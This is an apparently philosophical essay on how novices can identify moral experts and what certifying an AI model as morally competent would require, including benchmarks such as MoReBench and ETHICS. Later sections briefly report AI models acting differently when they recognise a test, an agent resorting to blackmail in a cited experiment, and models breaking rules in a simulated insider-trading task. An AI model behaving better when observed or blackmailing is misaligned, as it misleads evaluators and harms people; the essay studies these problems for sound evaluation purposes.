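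Such a record tests Adler's predictions but not the conclusions he draws from them. To be right for the reasons he gives, he must be right about both. If his predictions come true 90 per cent of the time, his view of what they imply is right 60 per cent of the time, and the two are unconnected, he is right for his own reasons in 54 per cent of cases. The families' reports can establish the first rate but not the second. His record of predictions therefore sets only an upper limit on how reliable he is, though a bad record can disqualify him. If only three in ten of his predictions came true, he could not be right for his own reasons more than 30 per cent of the time.

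When two advisers share a moral premise, checking their predictions can settle the whole dispute. Suppose a couple about to divorce consult two counsellors who both think the children's welfare should decide the matter. One expects the children to do better if their parents divorce, and the other worse. The couple can look at how the children of earlier clients have fared, and the forecaster will give more weight to the counsellor whose prediction fits that evidence better.

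To find out whether each counsellor's advice depends on the prediction, the couple should first ask whether she would change it if the prediction turned out to be false. If she says she would still tell them to stay together because marriage vows are binding, they can't test her verdict by how the children's lives turn out. Helen's family could put the same question to their advisers. Adler would probably say he would recommend stopping even if most families regretted it, because the tube does Helen no good. Brandt would say he would keep feeding her even if every family were glad to have stopped.

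## Whether recognizing good moral judgment requires having it

Neither man's verdict on Helen depends on anything her family could later observe, so the family has to use its own moral judgment to choose between the two men. According to the redundancy premise, if that judgment is good enough to choose an adviser, the family doesn't need one.

The shopkeeper and his aunt are one example of how judging an answer can be easier than finding it. His neighbours could judge by the outcome, but people can often judge an answer before seeing its results. A man who has puzzled over a crossword clue all morning can see at once that his wife's answer is right, and students can follow proofs that none of them would have discovered.

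### Following a reason one would not have found

Suppose a daughter asks doctors not to tell her elderly mother that she has cancer, because the news would crush her. Helen's sister hears the story and thinks the doctors should agree, since the daughter knows her mother best. A friend then suggests that the doctors ask the mother how much she wants to know and whether she would like someone else to hear the rest. Helen's sister immediately sees that this is better, because it spares the mother if she would rather not know and keeps nothing from her if she wants to know. She might never have thought of it herself, but she doesn't need to take her friend's word that it is better.

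In *Cognitive islands and runaway echo chambers*, C. Thi Nguyen argues that Cholbi overlooks people like the sister because Cholbi has in mind a complete moral incompetent who needs a guide. Most people who ask for moral advice have some moral skill and want help from someone with more. Even equals can help each other. Nguyen imagines a teacher who must decide today whether to report a student for plagiarism. The teacher's friend Samantha nearly always reaches the conclusions he would reach after a month of thought, but she does so in a moment. He has reason to follow her advice today, although his judgment is as good as hers when he has enough time.

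Nguyen then considers a harder problem. If the sister rates people by how often they agree with her, anyone who disagrees gets a lower rating, so she could find her equals but never anyone better. Nguyen replies that she can also consider how they came to agree. He describes an academic adviser, Scott, who keeps challenging his student's considered views with new arguments. The student usually finds these arguments better than his own and changes his mind. The student judges each argument for himself, but since the better ones keep coming from Scott, he has reason to think Scott the better judge. This resembles McGrath's proposed record of who has come round to whose view, and as with that record, the student must also count the times Scott came round to his.

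In another of Nguyen's cases, a friend called Judith shares his moral intuitions and explains them far better than he can, which he takes as a sign that she understands more. But a clever person can also find good-sounding reasons for a prejudice, and Nguyen mentions that utterly selfish people may find their own views expressed with convincing clarity in Ayn Rand. Scott's student has better evidence, because Scott's arguments went against what the student already believed.

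### Coarse and fine judgment

Some moral skill is a matter of noticing things, and a person may have the moral concepts but lack this skill. Sliwa describes a woman who tries hard to be polite but can't always tell whether her own emails are rude. She knows what rudeness is and would recognize an open insult, but two drafts may seem equally polite to her when her friend finds one clearly more polite. Sliwa says that the friend makes finer distinctions than the woman does, and finds nothing mysterious in the woman learning that her friend is the better judge.

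Sliwa compares this skill to reading X-rays. A beginner knows what a tumor is, but she has to see many X-rays before she can tell which white blotches are signs of disease and which are flaws in the image. Applying moral concepts may take similar practice. Someone who grew up with many siblings may notice unfairness that an only child misses, though Sliwa adds that such a background doesn't guarantee this.

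The beginner has two ways to find out that her supervisor reads X-rays better than she does. The supervisor can trace the edge of a faint shadow until the beginner sees it too, and a surgeon may later find the tumor. The woman with the emails can check her friend's judgment in roughly similar ways. Her friend can point to the phrase that sounds like a reproach, and some recipients will complain. But complaints don't settle whether an email is rude, because on Sliwa's account it is rude only if offense would be reasonable. Helen's family can ask their advisers to point things out, but they have no later check like the surgeon's discovery.

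In *Could Testimony Be the Sole Source of Justification for Moral Belief?*, Jones (2025) discusses a similar case, in which Jimmy sits on a hiring committee and defers to its female members because they notice signs of sexism in applicants that he misses. Jones uses the case to defend the idea that we can be justified in believing a moral claim because someone tells us it is true, without any evidence that she is reliable. If that is right, the first premise of the sceptic's argument is false. This would help Jimmy, whose colleagues agree with one another, more than Helen's family, whose advisers contradict each other.

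### Screening advisers with cases

How much a coarse judge can learn about finer ones depends on which cases she uses. Suppose that 20 per cent of the people who might advise Helen's family are experts, 60 per cent are *repeaters*, who have no special insight and give the common-sense answer, and 20 per cent are unreliable. The family first gives each candidate 20 easy cases, like the one about the nurse who stands to inherit. Experts and repeaters get each case right with probability 0.95, and unreliable candidates with probability 0.6. Anyone with at least 18 right answers passes.

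An expert or a repeater passes with probability 0.92, and an unreliable candidate with probability 0.004. By Bayes' rule, the probability that someone who passes is an expert is

(0.2 × 0.92) / (0.2 × 0.92 + 0.6 × 0.92 + 0.2 × 0.004) ≈ 0.25

The test eliminates nearly all the unreliable candidates but raises the chance of having found an expert only from 0.20 to 0.25. A thousand easy cases couldn't raise it further, because experts and repeaters answer them equally well.

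Now the family adds ten harder cases, like the one about the mother with cancer. They might have got these wrong by themselves, but they can judge them once someone has explained the reasons. Experts get each one right with probability 0.9 and repeaters with probability 0.6. An expert then gets at least eight right with probability 0.93, and a repeater with probability 0.17. For someone who passes both tests, the probability of being an expert is

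(0.25 × 0.93) / (0.25 × 0.93 + 0.75 × 0.17) ≈ 0.65

Passing another ten such cases would raise it to about 0.91.

These figures assume that the family marks every harder case correctly. If they marked 15 per cent of those cases wrongly, and their mistakes were unrelated to the candidates' mistakes, they would turn away more than a third of the experts, but the probability that someone who passes is an expert would fall only from 0.65 to 0.62.

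Other kinds of mistake do far more damage. If the family lets each candidate argue for his own answers and finds them all convincing, everybody passes and the probability stays at 0.25. If they mark by common sense and ignore the reasons, the repeaters get full marks. Assuming that whether experts are right about a case doesn't depend on whether common sense is right, they would agree with common sense in only 58 per cent of the harder cases, so few would pass. A candidate who did pass would be an expert with probability 0.04, compared with 0.25 for one picked at random.

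The family can reduce the first danger by hearing the reasons from someone other than the candidate. For example, the hospital chaplain could present the best case she knows for each answer. The family would decide, reconsider the next day, and only then read what the candidate had written. The chaplain could still bias the test by leaving out a good reason, so two people with different views should prepare the cases.

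### Whether there are suitable cases

The argument over the redundancy premise now depends on whether there are enough of these intermediate cases and whether novices judge them well. The case of the mother with cancer seems to be one. Sliwa's schoolgirl, who can't tell whether her friends are teasing a new girl or bullying her, may be in another, if someone can point out that the new girl never gets to play a prank in return.

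In some cases, an explanation doesn't help. Nguyen imagines a man who knows he is often insensitive about race. His friend Jed tells him his Halloween costume idea is offensive. The man still can't see why, but he takes Jed's word for it because Jed judges well on the moral matters they can both see. Nguyen points out that this works only if good judgment in one part of morality is some evidence of good judgment in another. Nguyen finds that plausible because the case itself seems plausible.

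Helen's family needs the same assumption. A sceptic may say that a case on which novices can agree once they have heard the reasons was never hard in the sense that matters, because nearly all thoughtful people who had heard the reasons would judge it alike. The family can grant this. They chose these cases because they are difficult to answer and easy to mark, which is what makes them a useful test. But skill at such cases may not carry over fully to those on which people remain divided after hearing everything. Suppose that experts are right about cases like Helen's 70 per cent of the time and repeaters half the time. Someone who has passed both tests is then right about her with probability

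0.65 × 0.7 + 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.63

The family would do better to use cases close to Helen's, such as patients who refuse food or decisions about when to stop other treatments, because someone with good judgment about honesty may have a fixed and mistaken view about killing. Even then, Adler and Brandt might both pass.

### Advice to be weighed

The screening test is meant to find someone whose verdict the family could adopt. Lackey, in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, thinks this is the wrong way to use an expert. She contrasts two models. In the first, the expert is an *authority* whose word replaces the listener's own reasons, much as a driver stops at a red light without weighing the law against her need to hurry. The political philosopher Joseph Raz developed this account of authority, and Linda Zagzebski extended it to beliefs.

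The argument for treating experts as authorities is about track records. If an adviser is right more often than you are, then whenever you overrule him for your own reasons, you fall back to your own rate of error. Zagzebski illustrates this with experiments in which people and rats guess whether a light will flash red or green. If it flashes green 75 per cent of the time, rats learn to guess green every time and are right 75 per cent of the time. People guess green only about 75 per cent of the time, so they are right about 62.5 per cent of the time (0.75² + 0.25²).

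Lackey replies that people can match the rats' success without setting their own reasons aside. Someone who gives the better judge's word enough weight will side with him almost every time and do just as well. She can also do better than the rats by following him except when she is certain that he is wrong. Lackey imagines a churchgoer whose pastor tells her that women are morally inferior to men. If his word has replaced everything else she knows about men and women, she has no basis for recognizing that the claim is outrageous. If two authorities disagree, as Adler and Brandt do, she has no way to compare them.

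Lackey therefore prefers to treat an expert as an *adviser*, whose word is one piece of evidence among others. Jurors treat expert witnesses this way, and Lackey thinks hospitals use ethics consultants similarly. She argues that disagreement then does much less harm. Even if the family can't tell which man is more reliable, they can tell which one explains the issues more clearly, listens better and is more open to their concerns. The disagreement also gives them more evidence to weigh.

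These signs will help the family find someone to think with, but they have the same problem as Driver's comparison with art critics, since a clear and patient adviser may still be wrong. Lackey accepts that reliability matters too. She also considers the objection that some novices can't assess anything an expert tells them, such as someone who has no idea how to judge what a forensic scientist says about gunshot residue. She answers that such a person may still have plenty of evidence that the scientist is reliable. That seems right about forensic science, but in ethics, evidence of reliability is what the family is trying to find.

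Lackey's model does remove the need for a yes-or-no answer about whether Adler is an expert. If he has passed both tests and is right about Helen with probability 0.63, an evenly divided family should become 63 per cent confident in his verdict when they hear it. A good reason that they can follow may make them much more confident. The redundancy premise rules out this kind of help because it assumes that a person either doesn't need an adviser or has no basis for giving the adviser's word any weight.

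Weighing advice can mislead people with a stake in the answer. Sliwa warns that someone who fears her own bias may talk herself out of good advice if she keeps deliberating. If one of Helen's brothers is deeply in debt and will inherit her house, he might do better to defer to someone else's judgment, provided he chose that person before knowing what they would say.

### Cognitive islands

The screening test fails for a family that shares the repeaters' mistakes, and Nguyen thinks that people whose moral judgment is much worse than the family's face a worse version of the same problem. He calls a field a cognitive island if only people skilled in it can test others for that skill. Most fields are not like that. A passenger who knows nothing about aeronautical engineering can see that planes rarely crash, so she has reason to trust the profession and the licenses it awards. Outsiders can't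 test particle physics directly, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and anyone can see whether a reactor works. Outsiders also seem unable to test ethics directly, and Nguyen can think of no other field that depends on its results.

Nguyen allows that isolation comes in degrees. He calls a field a *cognitive swamp* if outsiders can check it in principle but find it very hard, and suggests finance before the mortgage crash as an example. Much everyday moral advice is probably a swamp too, since it has visible effects on people's lives and often rests on predictions. Helen's case is closer to a true island.

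On an island, a person has to choose her guides using the judgment she already has. Nguyen argues that if this judgment is roughly sound, she will choose good guides, who will improve it, and if it is badly flawed, she will choose bad guides, who will make it worse. He calls the second process a *runaway personal echo chamber*. It can happen to anyone who chooses experts by her own views, relies on them to check those views, and has no other way to discover a mistake. One of his examples is a man who admires seduction instructors and adopts moral guides who encourage him to lie to women. The guides confirm one another's views, and he grows more confident as his judgment gets worse.

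On an island, a conscientious person who checks her views with everyone she respects can still end up in the trap, even if nobody involved is lazy or dishonest. Nguyen contrasts this with the echo chambers that Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella found around conservative American media, where broadcasters deliberately turned their audience against other sources.

Nguyen concludes that these echo chambers are inevitable on any true island. A person could stop choosing whom to trust and listen to everybody equally, but when the philosopher Bert Baumgaertner tried this in computer models, it spread true beliefs only if the most confident people were also the most likely to be right. Otherwise it spread whichever beliefs were most entrenched.

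"Inevitable" seems too strong for someone whose moral judgment is bad only in some areas. Nguyen's man with the Halloween costume has a blind spot about race, but his judgment elsewhere leads him to a friend who corrects it. A racist who judges cruelty well might also find a better guide, if he respects someone for her kindness and she tells him how his jokes hurt people. Only people whose judgment is wrong nearly everywhere, or who reject anyone who disagrees with them on one subject they care about, are fully trapped by their bad judgment.

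Nguyen says that a person needs "a foot in the door", which people presumably get from their upbringing. Jones observes that mathematics has had child prodigies, such as Terence Tao, but that there seem to be no moral ones. He thinks we should expect this if moral learning depends on being told things. If he is right, even the best moral judge began as a child who trusted teachers she could not assess. Moral expertise would then grow out of other people's advice, which is hard to reconcile with the redundancy premise. Whether someone gets the right start would also depend largely on who brought her up.

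### Some judgment and the expertise sought

*The Problem of the Criterion* (Chisholm 1982) discusses a much older puzzle with the same structure. To tell true appearances from false ones, we need a good method. But to know that a method is good, we must know that it picks out the true appearances, which requires already knowing which ones are true. Chisholm borrows an illustration from Descartes, in which someone sorts a pile of apples into good and bad. We already have a method for sorting apples, because good ones look, feel and taste different from bad ones, but we still have to find one for sorting beliefs.

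Chisholm separates the question of what we know from the question of how we are to decide whether we know it. A sceptic holds that we can't answer either question without first answering the other, so we can't answer them at all. A *methodist*, in Chisholm's sense, starts with a criterion, as Locke and Hume did when they tested beliefs against sense experience. A *particularist*, such as Chisholm, starts with things she clearly knows, such as that she has a hand, and works out the criteria from them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion* includes a version for ethics by Michael DePaul, who asks which of our actions are right and what the criteria of right action are.

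Chisholm's sceptic challenges the claim that science and common sense are good methods because they leave us with good beliefs. If you can already see which beliefs are good, he asks, "why do you think you need a general method for sorting them out?" This is the redundancy premise applied to beliefs in general. A particularist can answer that she sees whether a belief is good only in some cases. She learns from the clear cases what to look for and then uses it to judge the doubtful ones.

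Helen's family can answer in the same way. When they test an adviser, they presuppose that the nurse may not stop the feeding for the sake of an inheritance, and that they can recognize a good reason about the mother with cancer, but they don't presuppose any answer about Helen. They would rely on the expertise they were looking for only if they needed the answer about Helen to mark the test. Using some moral judgment to find more of it is therefore not circular in the way the redundancy premise implies.

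Starting from clear cases does beg the question against someone who starts from different ones. Chisholm admits that particularism begs the question against its rivals, but thinks they also beg the question against it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another response, *reflective equilibrium*, in which we adjust our particular beliefs and general criteria until they fit together as well as possible. The family would be doing this if a trusted adviser led them to change their minds about a case that had seemed clear. But a slaveholder who adjusted his beliefs this way might end up with a coherent defense of slavery.

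All inquiry faces this problem to some extent, since even the couple with the cracked wall have to trust their eyes. But Nguyen points out that outside a cognitive island, our other abilities can reveal a mistake. If the couple misread the crack, they can still notice that the door beside it sticks. A family that misjudges the nurse will find out only through more moral judgment, their own or someone else's.

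### The argument that survives

With these corrections, the sceptic's argument becomes this:

1. A novice may treat someone as a moral expert only if she has evidence that the person is reliable on hard moral questions.
2. No independent check supplies enough of that evidence.
3. So she must also use her own judgment of cases that she can decide, alone or after hearing the reasons.
4. This gives her good evidence only if she decides most of those cases correctly, does not share the candidates' mistakes, and can expect skill on those cases to carry over to hard ones.
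5. So a novice whose moral judgment is badly mistaken cannot identify a moral expert, and a novice with fairly good judgment can do so only with limited confidence.

Unlike the original, this version allows that many people who need a moral expert can identify one, including most who would think to look. But a badly mistaken novice can't tell that she is mistaken, because the advisers she chooses will seem to pass the test.

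People with different moral outlooks will also approve different advisers. Nguyen calls a method of evaluating experts that everyone accepts a *public license*, and argues that morality cannot have one as long as it is a cognitive island and people disagree substantially about it. The difficulty may be small within a single family. But suppose Helen's brother hears the suggestion about the mother with cancer and still thinks the daughter's wish should decide the matter. He will mark that case differently from Helen, and perhaps several others, so they may choose different advisers. To show him that her choice is better, she would first have to persuade him about the cases.

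## What certifying an AI as morally competent would involve

If Helen's brother and sister mark the test cases differently, each can go to a different adviser. But a hospital that offers every family the same AI model has to choose for all of them, and it might look for a certificate that the model is morally reliable. The evidence the issuer would need depends on what the hospital wants the model to do.

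### Three claims a certificate might make

If the hospital wants the model to draft letters to patients' relatives, it needs to know that the model avoids gross wrongs, meaning conduct or advice that nearly all thoughtful people would condemn. One example would be telling the nurse who stands to inherit from Helen that he may stop her feeding. The *safety claim* is that the model avoids such wrongs. It could be true of a model that judges less obvious cases badly.

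Now suppose the model works unsupervised at night, deciding which relatives' messages are urgent enough to wake a doctor. The hospital would want it to judge about as well as a decent adult, and the claim that it does is the *parity claim*. The Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, an essay for general readers, suggests that current models probably reason about morality better than the median human. It recommends that doubters put a moral problem of their own to a very capable model. Readers who do this will judge the model by how convincing they find it, which would not distinguish Brandt from Adler, since both were convincing. Even if the parity claim is true, it gives Helen's family no reason to prefer the model's verdict to their own, though it might give one to the brother who is in debt and will inherit her house.

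The family could reasonably adopt the model's verdict on the tube only if the model judges better than they do. This is the *expertise claim*, the only one of the three that credits the AI with moral expertise. Whether it is true depends on who is asking. If a model is right in 65 per cent of hard cases, people who are right in 55 per cent would do better to follow it, but a hospice nurse who is right in 75 per cent would do worse. An issuer making the expertise claim would therefore have to state whom the model may advise and on what subjects.

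### Performance and competence

In 2026, Julia Haas and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities published *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* in *Nature*. Co-author Joshua May, a philosopher, explains the paper's main distinction in UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham. *Moral performance* is producing morally acceptable outputs, while *moral competence* is producing them because of the considerations that make them acceptable.

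Two models might both recommend that the doctors ask the mother with cancer how much she wants to know, one because nobody knows her wishes and the other because that is the usual textbook advice in stories about daughters and bad news. The difference would show if the mother had already told the doctors that she wanted to hear nothing. The first model would then change its answer, but the second might still recommend asking her.

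People who only want true answers may not care how a model arrives at them, just as they could rely on Grundmann's Max as long as he could reach his mathematician friend. But no examiner can test every case the hospital will use the model on, and Haas and colleagues argue that competence is probably the best evidence that a model will keep performing well when many people use it. On this view, a certificate needs evidence of competence.

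Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, add that we usually infer from a person's good moral answers that she understands the issues, but that a language model's good answers do not justify the same inference. They also note that some people reserve the term "moral competence" for beings capable of concern and responsibility. A certificate need not cover competence in this stronger sense, because advice that responds to the right considerations would help Helen's family whether or not the model cared about her. May doubts that any current system has even the weaker kind of competence, though he thinks future ones might.

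Haas and colleagues describe three obstacles to testing for competence. The *facsimile problem* is that a model may imitate moral reasoning by reproducing patterns in its training data. They propose testing for this with unfamiliar cases that have misleading surface features. Their example, as Tech Edition's *Google proposes a new method to test whether AI understands ethics* describes it, is a father who donates sperm so that his son can have a child, which resembles incest but raises different moral issues. Moore and Gottlieb's course slides, *Moral evaluations*, turn the example into a pair. In one version, the father insists on intercourse with his son's wife and asks her to hide it from her husband. In the other, he donates through a licensed clinic, and everyone knows and consents. A model that reacts only to the resemblance to incest will condemn both. A model that condemns only the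 first has responded to something relevant, but the versions differ in the intercourse, the secrecy and the consent, so an examiner would have to change these one at a time to find out what it responded to.

The second obstacle is *moral multidimensionality*, which means that many considerations bear on a single case and their importance depends on the context. Deceiving one's wife is usually wrong, but not if the aim is a surprise party, and doing it on a Tuesday instead of a Monday makes no difference. A competent model has to respond to morally relevant changes and ignore irrelevant ones, but models often respond to irrelevant ones too. Haas and colleagues cite a study in which models gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or asked for a brief reply in their own words.

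The last obstacle is *pluralism*. According to UAB Reporter, moral norms vary between cultures and areas of life, so no single test will suit every user, and writing tests for particular cultures may require a worldwide effort. Freire and colleagues describe pluralism within the model, which can answer from several incompatible moral outlooks without holding any of them. An issuer would therefore have to decide which outlooks are acceptable, and could not assume that a model would show users the same outlook it showed in the test.

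### Four places where a certificate can presuppose moral judgment

Sceptics object that certifying an AI as morally competent takes the same moral expertise that the certifier is trying to detect. This circularity could arise in setting the standard for a right answer, choosing the examiners or test cases, or inferring from the test results that the AI is competent in the use it is certified for.

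Writing an answer key for moral questions requires deciding what the answers are, so a high score seems to show only that the AI agrees with whoever wrote the key. This matters little for the safety claim, which can be tested with answers that nearly everyone accepts. Testing the expertise claim requires a key for hard cases, and a hospital that had one could consult it about Helen instead of the AI.

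Some researchers therefore mark a model's reasoning instead of its verdict. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar doubt that existing evaluations adequately assess the reasoning a moral adviser needs. The best-known attempt to mark reasoning is MoReBench, which has 1,000 scenarios and 23,018 criteria written by experts, according to *Language Model Moral Competence*, a review by the Australian research group MINT Lab. Such a test can allow that a dilemma has several defensible answers, but whoever writes the criteria still has to decide which considerations a good answer mentions. If one criterion rewarded recognizing that tube feeding is a medical treatment like any other, Brandt would lose a mark for the belief he and Adler disagree about.

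**The choice of examiners.** Whoever appoints the examiners has the same difficulty as Helen's family, who could not tell which of two advisers had better judgment. Using another AI as the examiner doesn't remove it. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, call this a bootstrapping problem, because we would first have to know that the AI examiner had the ability it was testing for. They compare it to students marking each other's homework. Surveys of ordinary people avoid the problem only if people rather than AI fill them in, and the paper cites a study in which up to 45 per cent of submissions involved AI.

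Professional philosophers wrote the criteria for MoReBench, and models' scores depend heavily on how those criteria are worded. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that 44 per cent of the criteria they examined were too specific by the benchmark's own rules. Rewriting these raised the average score of 13 models from about 71 to 89. However, the AI model GPT-5.4 identified the faulty criteria and proposed the new wording, and its own score rose by almost 20 points. Accepting the higher scores therefore means trusting GPT-5.4's judgement of what a good moral answer should contain.

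The developer might also examine its own model. According to *Governing AI through character*, an article about the public texts of the AI company Anthropic, the company's judgments often enter early, through its choice of principles, labels and thresholds, and through its deployment decisions. A test the company built on those same principles could show that the training had worked, but not that the principles were right.

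Whoever chooses the test cases has to know which features of a situation matter morally, and the test is partly meant to measure the ability to notice those features. MINT Lab reports that in Kilov, Hendy and colleagues' *Discerning What Matters*, language models generally did better than non-expert humans on standard published vignettes, but several did significantly worse than the humans on new cases that buried the relevant features among irrelevant details. The writers of the standard vignettes had already done part of the task by leaving out the irrelevant details.

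Deciding that a detail is irrelevant takes moral judgment too, but often very little. For their 2026 paper, Kilov and colleagues had an AI model add irrelevant details to 1,000 cases and asked two experts to check a sample. After 30 cases the experts agreed almost completely that the additions made no moral difference. The charge of circularity is weak when ordinary judgment is enough. It is stronger for hard cases, because disagreements about those are often about what is relevant. Adler thinks it matters a great deal that the tube does Helen no good, and Brandt thinks it doesn't matter at all, so they could not agree on which changes to her case ought to leave a model's answer unchanged.

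A certificate is useful only if the tested cases resemble the ones the AI will meet in use, in the respects that matter morally. It takes moral judgment to decide whether they do, and how many mistakes are tolerable. Suppose a model gets 95 per cent of test cases right, but nearly all its mistakes concern patients with dementia. A hospital can't decide from statistics alone whether to accept that.

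Kilov and colleagues warn that skill at analyzing written cases does not establish competence in practice. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, scored nine models from 0 to 1 on how coherent their choices were when they acted as agents in simulated jobs. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 when it was monitoring a chemical leak and 0.21 when a customer asked about a financial firm's data policies. They tested only three jobs, but their results show that success in one does not guarantee success in another.

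The issuer must also specify what she is certifying, because the same model can behave differently under different instructions or at a different *temperature*, the setting that controls how much chance enters into its choice of words. Libert and colleagues ran a simulated insider-trading scenario 300 times at each temperature setting. DeepSeek V3.1 broke the rules in about 5 per cent of runs at the lowest temperature and 53 per cent at a middle one. A certificate based on tests at the lowest temperature would not be valid at the middle one.

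Licensing surveyors involves a similar inference from a limited test, since no exam covers every house. But if the examiners pass bad surveyors, walls eventually crack and somebody revises the exam. People who certify a model to advise families like Helen's might never learn that they were wrong.

### How an AI differs from a human candidate

Helen's family could put perhaps thirty cases to Adler before he lost patience, whereas Libert and colleagues ran 10,500 trials on each model. Running many trials is most useful for the safety claim, because gross wrongs may be rare. If a model gives no grossly wrong answer to n independent questions, an examiner can be 95 per cent confident that its rate of gross wrongs is below about 3/n. With 10,500 questions the limit is one in 3,500, so a model that advised a million families might still give nearly 300 of them grossly wrong advice. This limit is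 too optimistic if the questions resemble one another. The 10,500 trials were versions of only three situations, so they provide little evidence about how a model would handle others.

Making a test longer doesn't correct errors in its answer key. Suppose that each question has two possible answers and that the key gives the wrong answer to 15 per cent of the questions. A model that is right 95 per cent of the time, and whose mistakes are independent of the key's, will score about 82 per cent (0.95 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.15) however long the test is. A model that has only learned to reproduce the opinions of the people who wrote the key will score 100 per cent.

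An examiner can also show an AI versions of a case that differ in one feature. Adler would remember the first version when he read the second and might adjust his answer to seem consistent, but an examiner can give a model each version in a separate conversation. In one of the simulated jobs, Libert and colleagues had models decide whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer, and raised the price in steps from a trivial fee to half her monthly pension. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended it in 96 per cent of runs at the lowest price and 2 per cent at the highest. This is good evidence that the price affected its choice, but the experiment doesn't settle the moral question of whether its threshold was right.

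One disadvantage of examining an AI is *contamination*, which means that the model saw the test, or something very like it, during training. In UAB Reporter, May argues that models have in effect already read the moral questions that experts devised for humans, along with the published commentary on them. In *Discerning What Matters*, scores were lower on new cases than on published ones, as we would expect if May is right. But the new cases were also harder to read, so the drop doesn't show how much of the success on published cases came from memory.

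Human candidates study past exams too, so examiners write new ones and keep them secret. Secrecy would also help in testing an AI, but it conflicts with the public purpose of a certificate. Brandt's supporters could not check whether a secret answer key counted their view of feeding tubes as a mistake. Once the examiners published the key, developers could train the next model on it, and they would have a reason to if hospitals bought only certified models. Libert and colleagues advise against training on their own scores because models might learn to follow rigid rules instead of adjusting to the situation.

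A model might also recognize when it is being tested and behave differently then. Suppose it recognizes 80 per cent of test cases and answers all of those acceptably, but gives grossly wrong advice in 5 per cent of the rest. It will give such advice in only 1 per cent of test cases, but in 5 per cent of the cases families bring to it. People also behave better when observed, but Helen's family can ask Adler's neighbours how he behaves at other times.

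Even a model that doesn't recognize a test may respond to small differences between the test and real use. Libert and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Lynch and others, in which an AI agent could resort to blackmail. Calling the agent "the AI system" instead of giving it a name affected its tendency to blackmail more than removing the explicit conflict of goals that was supposed to tempt it. An examiner could therefore get a misleading result because of an incidental choice of wording. Hospitals could reduce both dangers by having reviewers read a sample of the model's real conversations, if the families consented. The reviewers would still have to judge, without an answer key, whether the model had advised a family like Helen's well.

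## Scoring an AI against human moral verdicts

The simplest way to get an answer key for moral questions is to collect people's answers. Researchers gather short cases, ask people whether someone in each case acted wrongly, give the same cases to a model and count how often its answers match. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues built an early set of this kind, ETHICS, in 2020, with sections on everyday morality, duty, justice, utilitarianism and virtue. Researchers have also trained a model, Delphi, on 1.75 million human judgments, most of them from educated crowd workers in the United States, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

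A high score on such a test is evidence that a model can predict what these people would answer, but it doesn't show why the model gives those answers. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) compares models with human annotators on cases adapted from ETHICS, and finds that a model can match the majority's judgments while giving different moral grounds for them. A good predictor would also reproduce the crowd's mistakes. Kilov and colleagues compare such a predictor to a system that perfectly predicts how people answer arithmetic questions, including people who think division always makes a number smaller.

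### What researchers have tested

Snoswell and colleagues reviewed 69 papers, published between 2020 and mid-2025, that tested the ethical competence of language models. They found 2 papers from 2020 and 34 from 2024, and estimated that the number doubles about every 14 months. They sorted the papers by the cases used, the behaviour requested and the scoring method.

Sixty-six of the papers used a fixed set of cases, ranging from 8 medical vignettes to more than 97,000 versions of the trolley problem. Just over half of the papers used artificial dilemmas, and only a fifth used cases from real life. All but one asked models for verdicts. About half also asked for a justification, but none checked whether the justification was what had led the model to its verdict. Three tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information. In 52 papers, or three quarters, researchers marked the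 verdicts against a reference standard, set by crowd workers in some papers and by experts in others.

Snoswell and colleagues have a more basic objection than the complaint, made by other critics, that the crowd workers are unrepresentative. They argue that reasonable people disagree on most moral problems above a certain level of complexity, so a researcher has to combine many people's answers into one. Different ways of combining them produce different answer keys, and the researcher has no good way to choose among them. The combined answers may even contradict one another. Suppose three people answer three questions about Helen. The first thinks that tube feeding is a medical treatment and that families may stop any treatment that does no good, so Helen's family may stop. The second agrees that tube feeding is a treatment but thinks families may not stop every useless treatment, so Helen's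 family may not stop. The third accepts the rule about useless treatments but denies that tube feeding is a treatment, and also concludes that the family may not stop. By two votes to one, then, tube feeding is a treatment, families may stop useless treatments, and Helen's family may not stop. A model with consistent views would lose at least one mark against that key.

A moral question can have a right answer even when reasonable people disagree about it. Snoswell and colleagues claim only that, outside extreme cases, we can't access the right answers we would need to score a model. They would prefer to test whether the model is *reasonable*, a notion they adapt from the political philosopher John Rawls. A reasonable agent reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, supports them with adequate reasons, treats similar cases alike and makes only reasonable mistakes.

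Adler and Brandt would probably both pass such a test, so it wouldn't help Helen's family choose between them. The test is better suited to the safety claim, and perhaps to the parity claim. Someone also has to decide where the acceptable range ends, and in some societies a defence of slavery would have been well within that range.

### A test in five parts

The 2026 revision of *Discerning What Matters* describes a test with no answer key. Kilov and colleagues gave six models and some ordinary people the same short cases and asked for five things: the morally relevant features, a weight for each feature, the reason each one matters, an overall judgment, and any further information that would help. Other people compared pairs of answers and chose the better one on each task.

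Their first experiment used 12 published vignettes. The models were GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3, which are all old now. Twenty-two users of Prolific, an online survey platform, wrote the human answers, and the researchers selected the best one for each vignette. Another 590 Prolific users acted as assessors.

Kilov and colleagues used the assessors' choices to estimate a score β for each model, with the human answers at zero. Assessors prefer a model's answer to the human one with probability e^β / (1 + e^β). GPT-4o had the highest score for spotting relevant features, 0.33, which means assessors would choose its answer about 58 per cent of the time. It also did significantly better than the humans on three of the other four tasks, and no model did significantly worse on any.

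The second experiment used 12 new cases, written in plainer language and with the relevant features mixed among irrelevant ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored −0.35 at spotting the relevant features, so assessors would choose its answer only about 41 per cent of the time. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored −0.21 and DeepSeek −0.14. Claude and Gemini were also significantly worse than the humans at weighting the features, although Gemini was better at noticing missing information. No model differed significantly from the humans in giving reasons or reaching a conclusion. The comparison may have favoured GPT-4o, which had rewritten the cases before an independent moral philosopher chose the final 12, because a model may be better at spotting the relevant features in a text it wrote.

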